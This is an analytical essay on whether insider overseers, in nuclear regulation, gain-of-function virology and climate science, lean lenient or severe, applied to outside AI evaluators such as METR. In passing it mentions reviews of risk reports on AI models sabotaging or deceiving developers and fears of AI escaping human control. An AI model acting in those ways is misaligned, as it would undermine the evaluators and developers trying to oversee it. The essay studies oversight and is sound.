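# Insiders as overseers in nuclear power, virology and climate science, and what they suggest about AI evaluators

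## The question and the three precedents

The people who know enough to judge a dangerous technology usually come from the field that built it. Engineers from atomic energy programs later regulated reactors. Virologists have reviewed risky experiments on viruses. A few organizations that employ former AI company staff now test those companies' models. Overseers of this kind are mission-committed insiders, meaning that they come from the community they judge and share its purpose, whether or not money is involved.

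An AI evaluator is a person or body outside an AI company that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. Two of the best known are METR, an American nonprofit, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The field is small. Many evaluators, and many of the people whose work they check, worry that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes one source of that worry inside the companies, effective altruism, a movement that urges people to reason carefully about how to do the most good. Many of its followers took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed that AI could both advance humanity and do enormous harm. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have ties to the same movement and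 companies.

Critics draw opposite conclusions from this closeness. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI who fears human extinction from AI, argues that evaluators are too soft on the companies. It says evaluators have friends and future employers there, so they will want their assessments to look reasonable to those friends. The Trump administration and its allies see alarmism instead. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher rules and could handicap the United States. Sacks was attacking organizations linked to effective altruism in general. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticizes METR by name, as part of "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts."

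The critics' views of the danger do not determine which charge they make. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, calls predictions of AI doom "crank" claims but still considers the evaluators too entangled with the industry to count as independent.

The question is whether a shared fear of catastrophe pushes AI evaluators towards leniency or severity. A lenient evaluator tends to judge a risk lower, or demand less, than the evidence warrants, while a severe one tends to judge it higher or demand more. An evaluator could in principle be both, by overrating the danger of AI in general while underrating the danger of one trusted company's model.

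Rules about money do not answer this question. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks evaluators for expertise and independence, and begins its account of independence with a bar on owning shares in the company under evaluation. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs. An evaluator can meet both conditions and still share a worldview with the people whose work it evaluates. Three older groups of overseers, in nuclear power, virology and climate science, offer some evidence of how a shared worldview affects oversight.

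### Three precedents

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission was the main judge of reactor safety in the United States. It decided whether companies could build and run civilian nuclear plants, and on what conditions. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984) traces the agency's early regulatory work. The law also required the agency to promote nuclear power, and much of its technical staff had learned the subject inside the government's atomic program. Critics accused it of going easy on the industry. Congress broke it up and gave responsibility for safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the accusation persisted, and official inquiries after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 made versions of it. Bak-Coleman points out that the current plan to embed evaluators inside AI companies borrows from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice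 of stationing resident inspectors at power plants.

In early 2012, federal officials called the virologist Michael Imperiale and other members of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to a meeting in Maryland to decide whether journals should publish two papers on altering a lethal bird flu virus so that it might spread among people. Such work is gain-of-function research of concern, meaning experiments that scientists expect to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful to people. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* describes the meeting. The board had earlier recommended publishing the papers with some details removed, but that option was no longer available. Senior health officials, including Anthony Fauci, whose office had paid for the research, argued for publishing in full. The board voted to publish both papers. Imperiale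 found the public health argument compelling, but afterward he wondered, "what if something bad does happen?" Bryce Nickels, a molecular biologist who co-founded a group that lobbies for stricter rules, has since complained of "a group of insiders" who make policy with the goal of not hindering research. Many virologists complain instead that review is slow and opaque and catches harmless work.

Climate scientists judged how far human emissions were changing the climate and what would follow. They were themselves researchers in the field, and their best-known work is the series of assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that sums up the science. For two decades, skeptics accused them of alarmism, saying they over-interpreted the evidence of human influence and overreacted to it. Brysse and colleagues (2012), in *Climate change prediction*, argue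 that the scientists instead leaned towards caution, a tendency they call erring on the side of least drama.

### Two things an insider can care about

Nuclear engineers and virologists shared a commitment to the activity with the people they judged, meaning that they believed nuclear power or virus research was valuable and should go on. Climate scientists had concern about the hazard, meaning that they believed a danger was grave and neglected. People use "believing in the mission" for both, but each can exist without the other. A reactor engineer may dread a meltdown as much as anyone and still want more reactors, while a climate scientist has no professional reason to want more carbon dioxide in the air.

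People in the argument over AI differ in how they combine commitment to the technology with concern about its dangers. Officials who dismiss the danger as a hoax and want American AI to move faster are committed but unconcerned. The ControlAI adviser is concerned, and wants a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Others are both committed and concerned. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder with links to effective altruism, has spent for years on preventing loss of control over AI, and reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, as Scribner notes. Some AI evaluators may hold both attitudes too. If someone thinks that powerful AI is coming anyway and that one developer is more careful than its rivals, their fear of AI gives them a reason to want that developer to stay in business.

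So the precedents apply only partly to AI evaluators. If virologists were too lenient about virology, the most obvious explanation is their attachment to the field, and an evaluator who would be happy to see AI development stop has no similar attachment to it. Climate scientists are a better match for evaluators who are concerned about the hazard, but only a loose one, because they were not reviewing the safety claims of an oil company whose staff shared their alarm about warming.

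### Three different jobs

The overseers also did different work. The Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors, which meant deciding whether they could go ahead. A committee inside the US Department of Health and Human Services has done something similar since 2017, when the government lifted a pause on funding certain pathogen experiments and made new funding depend on the committee's approval. A refusal withholds federal money but does not outlaw the experiment. The 2012 biosecurity board had less power because it only gave advice. In a licensing system, the applicant usually has to show that the activity is safe, so a lenient overseer is one that asks for too little evidence.

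Reviewing a safety case is a narrower task. A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for some stated use. AI developers now publish similar documents, called risk reports, in which they argue how much catastrophic risk their models pose. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its Claude models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that help bring about a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the later model Claude Opus 4.6, considered whether the company had supplied adequate information and how rigorous its analysis was. A reviewer can agree with a developer's conclusion but find the argument for it poor and raise many objections, so the rate of agreement is a bad measure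 of how lenient reviewers are.

Climate scientists assessed a natural hazard, so no applicant was waiting for their permission. They estimated what the atmosphere, oceans and ice would do. In that role, leniency would mean underestimating the hazard. AI evaluators do some similar work when they measure what a model can do, regardless of what its developer has claimed. But a model, unlike the climate, is a company's property, and the ControlAI adviser stresses that companies have decided whether evaluators get access, when, and under what confidentiality terms.

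AI evaluators mostly review and measure models rather than license them. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight, and that its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude consisted of informal pilots. Its access has grown a great deal since then, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. This access does not give METR the authority of a licensing body. The ControlAI adviser believes that no outside evaluation has ever blocked or delayed a model. One commenter on the essay answered that AI laws now exist in the European Union, California and other places, and that evaluators helped bring them about. If that is right, evaluators' verdicts may come to have more of the force of a license,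 and the nuclear precedent would fit evaluators better than it does today.

### Too soft compared with what?

An overseer can make two kinds of mistake about a particular case. A false clearance approves something that is in fact too dangerous. A false alarm blocks or condemns something that is in fact safe enough. Seema Lakdawala, a flu researcher, described to Undark what looks like a false alarm from 2017: university biosafety officers had police confiscate a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses from her laboratory, and the university, by her account, later acknowledged that the viruses were not dangerous. (The university says it followed all appropriate protocols.)

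These mistakes differ from leniency and severity, which are tendencies measured against the evidence at the time. An overseer who reads the evidence correctly will still sometimes approve something that ends in disaster, through bad luck, and a careless one may never do so. Calling an overseer "too soft" means that the verdicts fall below some standard, and the charge is meaningless until the critic names that standard. There are four possible standards, and none is good enough alone.

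Later accidents are the most persuasive evidence that a regulator was too lenient, but often the least informative. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the evidence about a reactor supports a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident each year, and the regulator puts it at one in ten thousand. The regulator is lenient by a factor of ten. Yet the chance of ten years without an accident is about 99.0 percent on the higher figure and 99.9 percent on the lower, so a clean decade at one plant is almost no evidence of which figure is right. Over 10,000 reactor-years (say, 400 reactors for 25 years), the higher figure implies about ten accidents and the lower about one, so the error would be detectable. Nuclear power has enough plants and enough years for this check. Research on dangerous pathogens has far less to count, and its most important possible accident is in dispute. Nickels and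 others believe that Covid-19 came out of research. The virologist Felicia Goodrum calls a laboratory leak plausible but not probable, given the evidence for an animal origin.

Where forecasts exist, their outcomes are a better benchmark. Climate scientists made predictions with numbers and dates, which anyone can compare with what happened. AI evaluators have much less to compare. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure the chance that a more capable AI would work against human control, and that companies do not make standardized claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify.

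Other reviewers' verdicts are easier to get. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch co-wrote a paper that used data on laboratory infections to argue that gain-of-function studies carried a small but real risk of starting a pandemic. Prominent virologists replied that the paper misread the data and overstated the danger. A disagreement like this means that someone is wrong, but it doesn't show who. Agreement can also mislead if both reviewers come from the same community and have the same blind spots.

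Matched comparisons come closest to isolating the effect of an overseer's ties. A researcher gives the same file to insiders and outsiders, or finds pairs of cases that are alike except for the overseer's ties, and compares the verdicts. A difference shows that ties matter and in which direction, but it cannot show which group judged the risk correctly, because the outsiders may know less.

Some disputes about how strict a review is would remain even with a perfect benchmark, because they are about how much safety to demand. The ControlAI adviser wants AI companies to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that their work will not kill everyone. By that standard almost any approval is lenient, even one based on a perfect estimate of the risk. Imperiale, by contrast, objected to reviewers taking even three months to respond when he was asked about a pathogen review that had dragged on.

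The precedents are also a biased sample. Nuclear regulation and virus research come to mind as warnings largely because something went badly wrong, or may have. Suppose insiders oversaw a hundred hazardous programs and five ended in disaster. Anyone who studied only those five would find that insiders had overseen every one, but would learn nothing about the other ninety-five or about how outsiders would have done. False clearances are also easier to see than false alarms, because a false clearance can lead to an evacuation and a public inquiry, while a false alarm usually means only that an experiment is never run.

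Undark found one such quiet decision. In February 2022 a team applied for federal money to study why certain mutations helped the Covid-19 virus spread, using a weakened version of the original strain. The National Institutes of Health sent the proposal to the health department's special committee over the team's objections. After more than a year of exchanges with officials, the team submitted its full materials in January 2024. In July it learned that the committee had refused, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. No scandal followed, and the refusal became public only because one of the scientists described it anonymously. It may have been a false alarm or a sensible decision. We also can't tell whether insiders were being strict with their own field, because the names of the committee's members are secret.

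## What theory predicts when overseers share a mission

One can infer little about a committee's leanings from even a full list of its members without some reason to expect insiders to lean one way. Economists, legal scholars and psychologists have offered several reasons, but they disagree about whether closeness matters when nobody gains from it. Some of their theories allow an insider to be harsher than an outsider.

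### Capture with and without payment

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit." He was describing what people now call regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves those it regulates rather than the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used that phrase in his article.

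Stigler argued that an industry often has more reason than voters to follow the policies that affect it. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, but each voter's share was too small to make the policy worth studying, while the oil industry had a great deal at stake. An industry in that position gives a political party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, and gets favorable rules in return. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight from the railroads. Limits were higher in states where farmers owned more trucks, and where railroad hauls were long enough that trucks posed little threat. States with better roads also tended to have higher limits, so the public's interest in its highways may have mattered too.

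On this account, shared beliefs play no part, and an overseer who can gain nothing from the industry has no reason to favor it. Stigler thought it a mistake to "preach to the commissioners" of a railroad regulator. To get different decisions, reformers would have to change the commission's political support and end the rewards commissioners get for serving the carriers.

A captured regulator can also serve an industry's leaders by being severe with newcomers. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new major airline start up since 1938, which suited the existing ones. The theory has limits as a general law. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

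Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American bank regulators repeatedly loosened rules in ways the banks wanted. Some of them may simply have believed that free financial markets were good for the public. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argues that they accepted this belief so easily because of cultural capture, in which an industry influences its regulators through shared identity, status and personal ties rather than through money or jobs.

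Identity matters because people trust those they regard as their own kind. In experiments that Kwak draws on, people sorted into arbitrary groups gave more money to members of their own group and punished them less. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. A bank executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, whom he mistook for one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

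People also defer to those they look up to, even when the source of the status is irrelevant. In one experiment, players offered more money to people whom the researchers had labeled "stars," supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz. Bank regulators had a more defensible reason to defer, because many could not follow the mathematics of the new risk models but knew that famous economists endorsed them.

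Relationships can influence overseers because people want those they meet often to think well of them. Kwak cites a study of supermarket cashiers whose speed depended on how productive the colleagues behind them were, but only when they shared enough shifts. A blogger whom the US Treasury had invited to a meeting wrote that he left more sympathetic to the officials than when he arrived, and so had been "corrupted, a little." According to Kwak, this pressure affects even regulators who don't want a job in the industry.

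Each of these channels can make an overseer more lenient or more severe. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. For them, living up to that identity means standing up to polluters. An AI evaluator who identifies with "people trying to prevent a catastrophe" might be severe for the same reason. But if that group includes the staff of the company under review, the same identity favors leniency towards that company, and perhaps severity towards its rivals.

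Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most where regulators and industry staff are alike and know one another, where the industry has high status and a social purpose that regulators can share, and where the issues are technically complex. A safety-minded AI developer and its evaluators nearly fit this description.

Cultural capture is hard to prove because, as Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, regulatory decisions always have more than one sufficient explanation. Kwak (2013) recalls in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* that the difficult part of the original work was telling cultural capture from ordinary ideology. One way to separate them is to compare how an official treats different firms. An official who believes in free markets should go easy on every bank, whereas one influenced by personal ties should go easier on the banks whose people they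 know.

### When an agency should want a biased official

Kwak sees a regulator's sympathies as a weakness to guard against, but Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argues that agencies should often hire people for those sympathies. The argument is about effort. An official has to work to find out whether a client deserves a favorable decision, such as a benefit, a visa or freedom from a tax audit, and the agency cannot see how hard the official is working.

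A 2004 draft of *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* sets out the full model. In the model, an official can mistakenly approve an undeserving client or refuse a deserving one, and both mistakes harm society equally. Working harder makes the right decision more likely, but the official dislikes the effort. The official may also be sympathetic, and pleased when the client does well, or hostile, and pleased when the client does badly.

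The agency could pay for effort, but it saves money by hiring someone who already wants to get the answer right. A sympathetic official will work hardest when careful work helps the client, and a hostile one will work hardest when it hurts the client.

A patient being assessed for heart surgery wants the operation only if it is necessary. An accurate assessment serves the patient, so the agency should want a doctor who cares about patients as much as possible. A tax cheat, by contrast, wants to avoid an audit at least as much as an honest taxpayer does. Careful inspection hurts tax cheats more than it helps honest taxpayers, so the agency should want suspicious inspectors.

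Many cases fall in between. People want medical tests or welfare payments more when they need them, but would accept them regardless. Here the answer can depend on who complains. If an official wrongly refuses clients, they will protest and a supervisor may correct the mistake, but clients who are wrongly approved keep quiet. Clients therefore keep most of the errors in their favor and get some of the others reversed, which makes a careless official more attractive to them.

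In the model, accuracy helps the client on balance if the value of approval to a deserving client, times the chance that a wrongful refusal stands, exceeds the value of approval to an undeserving client, times the chance that a wrongful approval stands. In an invented example, approval is worth 1 to a deserving client and 0.8 to an undeserving one, and supervisors catch 10 percent of mistakes of either kind. The products are 0.90 and 0.72, so a sympathetic official works harder than a hostile one. If complaints raise the share of wrongful refusals that supervisors catch to 45 percent, the first product falls to 0.55, below the second, and the agency should prefer a hostile official even though the clients' needs have not changed.

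By this logic, an AI developer that wants to know whether its model is dangerous resembles the surgery patient, and a friendly evaluator would investigate most thoroughly for it. A developer that wants a clean report whether or not the model is dangerous resembles the tax cheat. Complaints also favor the developer, because it can contest a wrongly alarming finding but has little reason to contest a wrongly reassuring one. The public would bear the harm from a false clearance but rarely knows enough to object.

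The model can't be used to predict whether a friendly evaluator's verdicts will be lenient. In the model, the agency can see whatever evidence the official finds, so bias affects how hard the official looks but not what the official reports. An evaluator who works with confidential material has more freedom to slant the conclusion. The model also treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which may be suitable for a welfare payment but is poorly suited to a possible catastrophe.

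An agency that cannot tell what applicants really think can also end up with both the officials it most wants and those it least wants. Suppose it runs a welfare program and wants strict officials. People who strongly dislike undeserved claims will apply because checking claims carefully satisfies them. People with the strongest sympathy for claimants will apply too, because by checking carelessly they can let through claims that someone else would have stopped. They care enough to accept the risk of losing the job. People with moderate views have little reason to want the work at a modest wage.

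This sorting requires strong feelings and real discretion, so it should not happen among clerks who stamp driving licenses. It also weakens if the wage is high enough to attract everyone. And it assumes people care about outcomes, not about their own part in them. Real pacifists may refuse to join an army at all, but on the model's assumptions an army should attract them, since a reluctant soldier would kill fewer people than whoever would otherwise serve.

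Both possibilities matter for insiders committed to a mission. A body that reviews a controversial technology could attract its strongest supporters and its strongest opponents. The body would then look balanced on average, even though each verdict depended on which reviewer handled the case. But if the opponents think that working alongside the industry would make them complicit, they will stay away, as the pacifists do, and the remaining reviewers will be friendlier to the industry than the public is.

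### How wishes affect the reading of evidence

An overseer who works hard and reports honestly may still misread the evidence through motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one wants to reach. Ziva Kunda's *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990) argued that people do this only as far as they can construct a reasonable-looking justification.

One way a shared mission can make overseers lenient is through uneven scrutiny. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes research suggesting that people accept welcome information quickly and analyze unwelcome information until they find grounds to dismiss it. Each objection may be sound, but the reasoning is still biased because they don't look for similar flaws in the welcome evidence. A reviewer could therefore write a careful, well-argued report and still be lenient.

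Wishes are difficult to separate from earlier beliefs because people often want their existing beliefs to be true. A scientist who doubts a surprising result may be protecting a favorite theory, or may have good reasons to expect the result to be wrong. Celniker and Ditto's *Of preferences and priors* (2024) addressed this problem in four studies with 4,010 participants. As Hutmacher and colleagues describe the design, participants said whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then rated the methods of a made-up study. Only some knew the study's results. Both beliefs and wishes biased the ratings.

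*The Heart Trumps the Head* (2017) separated the two in another way, by asking 811 people which candidate they wanted to win an election and which they expected to win. People changed their forecasts more when new evidence favored the candidate they wanted. The effect was modest, accounting for about 4 percent of the variation in how much their forecasts changed, after allowing for the other factors in the analysis.

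Expertise does not reliably prevent this bias. Hutmacher and colleagues cite work in which clinical psychologists making diagnoses favored information that fitted their preferred view. They also report that the bias is stronger when evidence is ambiguous, and that incentives for accuracy can reduce it. Evidence about a rare catastrophe is usually ambiguous, and overseers may never learn whether their judgment was right.

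Which conclusions are unwelcome depends on the insider. A virologist committed to the research would not want to learn that a type of experiment is too dangerous to continue. The answer is less obvious for someone concerned about the hazard. Evidence that AI models deceive their developers is frightening, but it also vindicates a person who has warned of it for years. The same person may not welcome evidence that a company they admire has built such a model, especially if friends work there. Motivated reasoning could make that evaluator too quick to believe that AI models are deceptive in general and too slow to believe it of that company's model.

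### Fear and trust in one decision

A simple decision rule shows how these attitudes combine. Let p be the overseer's probability that an activity is dangerous. Let C_FC be the cost of a false clearance and C_FA the cost of a false alarm, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. Clearing the activity has an expected cost of p × C_FC, because clearance is a mistake only if the activity is dangerous. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FA. Clearing is cheaper when

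p < C_FA / (C_FA + C_FC).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, as in Prendergast's model, the threshold is one half. As a false clearance becomes worse relative to the other mistake, the threshold falls, and an activity must look safer before the overseer will clear it.

Fear of the hazard lowers the threshold, and trust in the developer lowers p. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a neutral overseer thinks a false clearance is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10, and before seeing the test results this overseer also puts the probability of danger at 0.10. A fearful overseer thinks a false clearance is nineteen times as bad, which gives a threshold of 0.05, but trusts the developer and so puts the probability of danger at 0.02 before seeing the results.

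Now a test produces evidence that doubles the odds of danger, meaning the probability of danger divided by the probability of no danger. The neutral overseer's odds rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 0.18. The fearful overseer's rise from 1:49 to 2:49, a probability of about 0.04. The neutral overseer therefore refuses clearance, while the fearful one grants it. The last row of the table adds an overseer who is equally fearful but has no special trust in the developer.

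| Overseer (invented numbers) | Threshold | Before the test | After the test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.18 | Refuse |
| Fearful, trusts the developer | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Clear |
| Fearful, no special trust | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 | Refuse |

The two fearful overseers could be the same person reviewing two companies. Both would truthfully say that they demand more safety than the neutral overseer does. But the trusting one would refuse only if evidence raised the odds of danger about 2.6-fold, while any evidence of danger would make the neutral one refuse.

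The trusting overseer is lenient only if the trust goes beyond the evidence for it. If the developer's record justifies starting at 0.02, clearing the activity is the right decision given those stakes, and the neutral overseer has overestimated the risk. A critic therefore needs to examine the grounds for the trust, because how much the overseer fears the hazard doesn't show whether the trust is justified.

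Motivated reasoning can also change the decision when a case is close. Suppose the fearful overseer starts with a probability of 0.04. Evidence that doubles the odds should raise this to about 0.08, well over the 0.05 threshold. But if the overseer finds fault with the unwelcome result until it seems to raise the odds by only a fifth, the probability stays just below 0.05 and the activity goes ahead.

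Fear can also make a false alarm worse in the eyes of an evaluator who wants a careful developer to stay ahead of reckless rivals. If a false alarm becomes five times as bad, the ratio goes from 1:19 to 5:19 and the threshold rises from 0.05 to about 0.21. The fearful overseer with no special trust would then clear the activity, because 0.18 is below the new threshold. An evaluator can therefore clear a model without believing it is safe, if they believe the alternative is worse.

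A simpler explanation for a lenient verdict is that the evaluator needs something from the company. Someone who hopes to work there, or who will lose access to its models after a harsh report, has a reason to be lenient whatever they believe about AI. Under Stigler's theory, this would be the first explanation to check. If career and access are the cause, evaluators should be more lenient the more they depend on the company, and those who do not fear AI should be as lenient as those who do. If shared concern is the cause, evaluators who fear AI should be more lenient toward a company they trust than toward a rival that offers the same access and job prospects.

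The two causes are hard to separate, because people who move between evaluators and companies also create friendships between them. Kwak adds that interests can shape beliefs. A regulator who would benefit from siding with industry can avoid an uneasy conscience by coming to believe that industry is right. Researchers have begun to look for the effects of closeness among working overseers, such as bank supervisors. But when a verdict suits an evaluator's career, friendships and convictions all at once, it is impossible to tell from the verdict alone which of them produced it.

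## Official inquiries into nuclear regulators

Investigators with legal powers can find out how a regulator reached a verdict by reading internal memos, questioning officials separately and comparing what those officials knew with what they did. Nuclear regulators have faced several inquiries of this kind. Some investigators blamed an attachment to nuclear power, while others blamed cost, ignorance or poor information from the companies.

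### The Atomic Energy Commission's two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, Walker (2000) calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible." Walker had little reason to exaggerate the AEC's faults, since he was the staff historian of the agency that took over its regulatory work. He calls his account of events after 1971 tentative.

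The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was under pressure to show results in developing nuclear power. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would win what one commissioner, Thomas Murray, called a "nuclear power race." Utilities hesitated to build reactors because of the cost and the danger. The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC repeatedly threatened to make the agency build reactors itself if private companies did not act quickly. In 1955 another commissioner, Willard Libby, warned that unnecessary regulation could kill a great benefit to mankind.

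In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) sent the application to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts. The panel replied that there was too little information to be confident the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's own regulatory staff was more optimistic, because the company had agreed to run tests on the open questions. During the review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

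The commissioners granted a conditional permit by three votes to one. Harold Vance, who voted for it, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but argued that waiting "might delay a very important program." Before the vote, the agency had refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the panel's report.

This episode comes close to a matched comparison because several groups judged the same application. The panel's members were recognized authorities on reactors, so they belonged to the same technical community as the staff, but they did not have to answer to Congress for the industry's growth. That suggests the duty to promote nuclear power mattered more than membership in the field. The comparison is imperfect, since it is easier for advisers to be cautious when somebody else will take the blame for delay. Murray's actions also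 don't fit any simple theory, because he had warned of the race with the Soviet Union as loudly as anyone, yet he cast the vote against the permit and took the panel's concerns to Congress.

Some of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, without a dangerous release of radiation. Vance's remark shows that the commissioners knew ten years earlier that they were lowering their usual standard, but one accident can't show whether they had misjudged the odds of an accident.

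The AEC's next big safety dispute was about emergency cooling. A reactor's fuel stays hot after shutdown, so if a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. Until the mid-1960s the AEC assumed that the containment building around the reactor would hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. The advisory panel doubted this for the much larger reactors that utilities had begun to order, and in 1967 an AEC task force agreed that a melted core could break through the containment. Public safety now depended on the emergency core cooling system, which pumps water back into the reactor.

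Nobody had tested these systems properly. The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho, but it diverted money from that project and other safety research to fast breeder reactors, despite complaints from the panel and the regulatory staff. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran a small preliminary test. They heated a simulated core electrically, let the water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. About 90 percent of the coolant flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

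The simulated core was nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the plumbing was different, so the experiments did not prove that real systems would fail. They did cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict that real systems would work. According to Walker, the agency tried to keep the results from the public and withheld them from its overseers in Congress. The AEC announced interim rules in June 1971, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. Utilities were demanding faster licensing at the time, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder program.

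Under the interim rules, some plants would have had to run at lower power. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, called the rules vague, and some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared its doubts. The agency held public hearings that lasted 135 days. According to the historian Thomas Wellock, quoted in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022), a central theme of the hearings was the accusation that the AEC was "suppressing information and intimidating dissenting staff." This accusation came from opponents of nuclear power. The evidence that the agency hid the test results is stronger, because it comes from the regulator's own historian. After the hearings, the AEC issued a somewhat revised rule and, unusually, applied it to plants that already had licenses.

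Not every insider who dissented was right. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at an AEC-funded laboratory, said that if everyone in the country received the radiation dose the rules allowed, 17,000 more people would develop cancer each year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Gofman called the AEC's position "legalized murder." Most radiation specialists thought the two men had greatly overstated the danger from nuclear plants, partly because the whole population could not receive a dose limit set for someone standing at a plant's boundary all year. The AEC rejected their claims but in 1971 proposed design targets that would cut permitted releases about a hundredfold. Insiders could evidently judge nuclear power harshly, and the agency could tighten its rules when the public was worried enough.

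By then critics were comparing the AEC to a fox guarding a henhouse. After the breeder dispute, congressional staff had considered splitting the agency but advised against it, mainly because they thought it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 gave the idea new support, partly because President Nixon wanted an agency that could license plants faster. Congress voted in 1974 to split the AEC, moving its development work to one agency and its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

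Congress removed the duty to promote nuclear power, but the regulatory staff who had worked under it moved to the NRC. The NRC's early years are therefore a rough test of whether the duty or the staff had mattered more.

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the reactor's core melted, although very little radioactivity got out.

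President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Most members came from outside nuclear power, including a state governor, a union leader and a woman who lived near the plant, but one was a professor of nuclear engineering. The commission took more than 150 formal depositions, heard witnesses under oath and reported within seven months.

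The Kemeny Commission concluded that the AEC's old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC, and it saw signs of that philosophy in key officers below the five commissioners. It thought the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety.

One of its examples was how the NRC treated "generic" problems, meaning ones that affected several plants. Once the staff labeled a problem generic, a company no longer had to solve it before getting a license for its plant. The Kemeny Commission accepted this in principle, as long as someone made sure the problem was solved in good time. But the NRC had no strict procedure for ensuring this, and the label was a convenient way to put off a hard decision. The damaged reactor at Three Mile Island had been running under a license for 13 months with several safety issues still open.

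The Kemeny Commission's other example was the NRC's treatment of older plants. The commission accepted that companies would need reasonable time to meet new standards, but it found no evidence that the NRC had systematically considered, before the accident, which older plants needed improvement. It attributed this reluctance to "the old AEC attitude."

Many of the problems the Kemeny Commission found had little to do with anyone's attitude to nuclear power. The NRC asked applicants to analyze accidents in which one system failed, but not accidents in which two failed independently. It paid close attention to equipment and very little to the people operating it. The inspection manual was so long that many inspectors did not understand what they were supposed to do, and they often relied on the companies' own records. Nobody searched reports from working plants for patterns. In September 1977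 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

Walker explains that regulators and companies had both assumed that a reactor was most likely to lose cooling water through a break in a large pipe, so both had studied small leaks much less. People with the same training can make the same mistake without wanting to favor anybody. The Kemeny Commission thought that the sheer number of regulations had done harm, because companies concentrated on complying with them and gave less thought to safety as a whole.

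To change attitudes, it wanted a single administrator from outside the NRC to replace the five commissioners and bring "new blood" into the staff. President Carter kept the five-member structure but replaced the chairman.

These findings support the idea that a commitment to nuclear power can outlast the legal duty to promote it. However, the Kemeny Commission mostly inferred the old philosophy from the agency's practices, which could also reflect the rules and backlog that the staff brought from the AEC. To separate the effect of the staff's beliefs from that of the inherited rules and backlog, an investigator would have to compare the decisions of officials who came from the AEC with those of later NRC hires.

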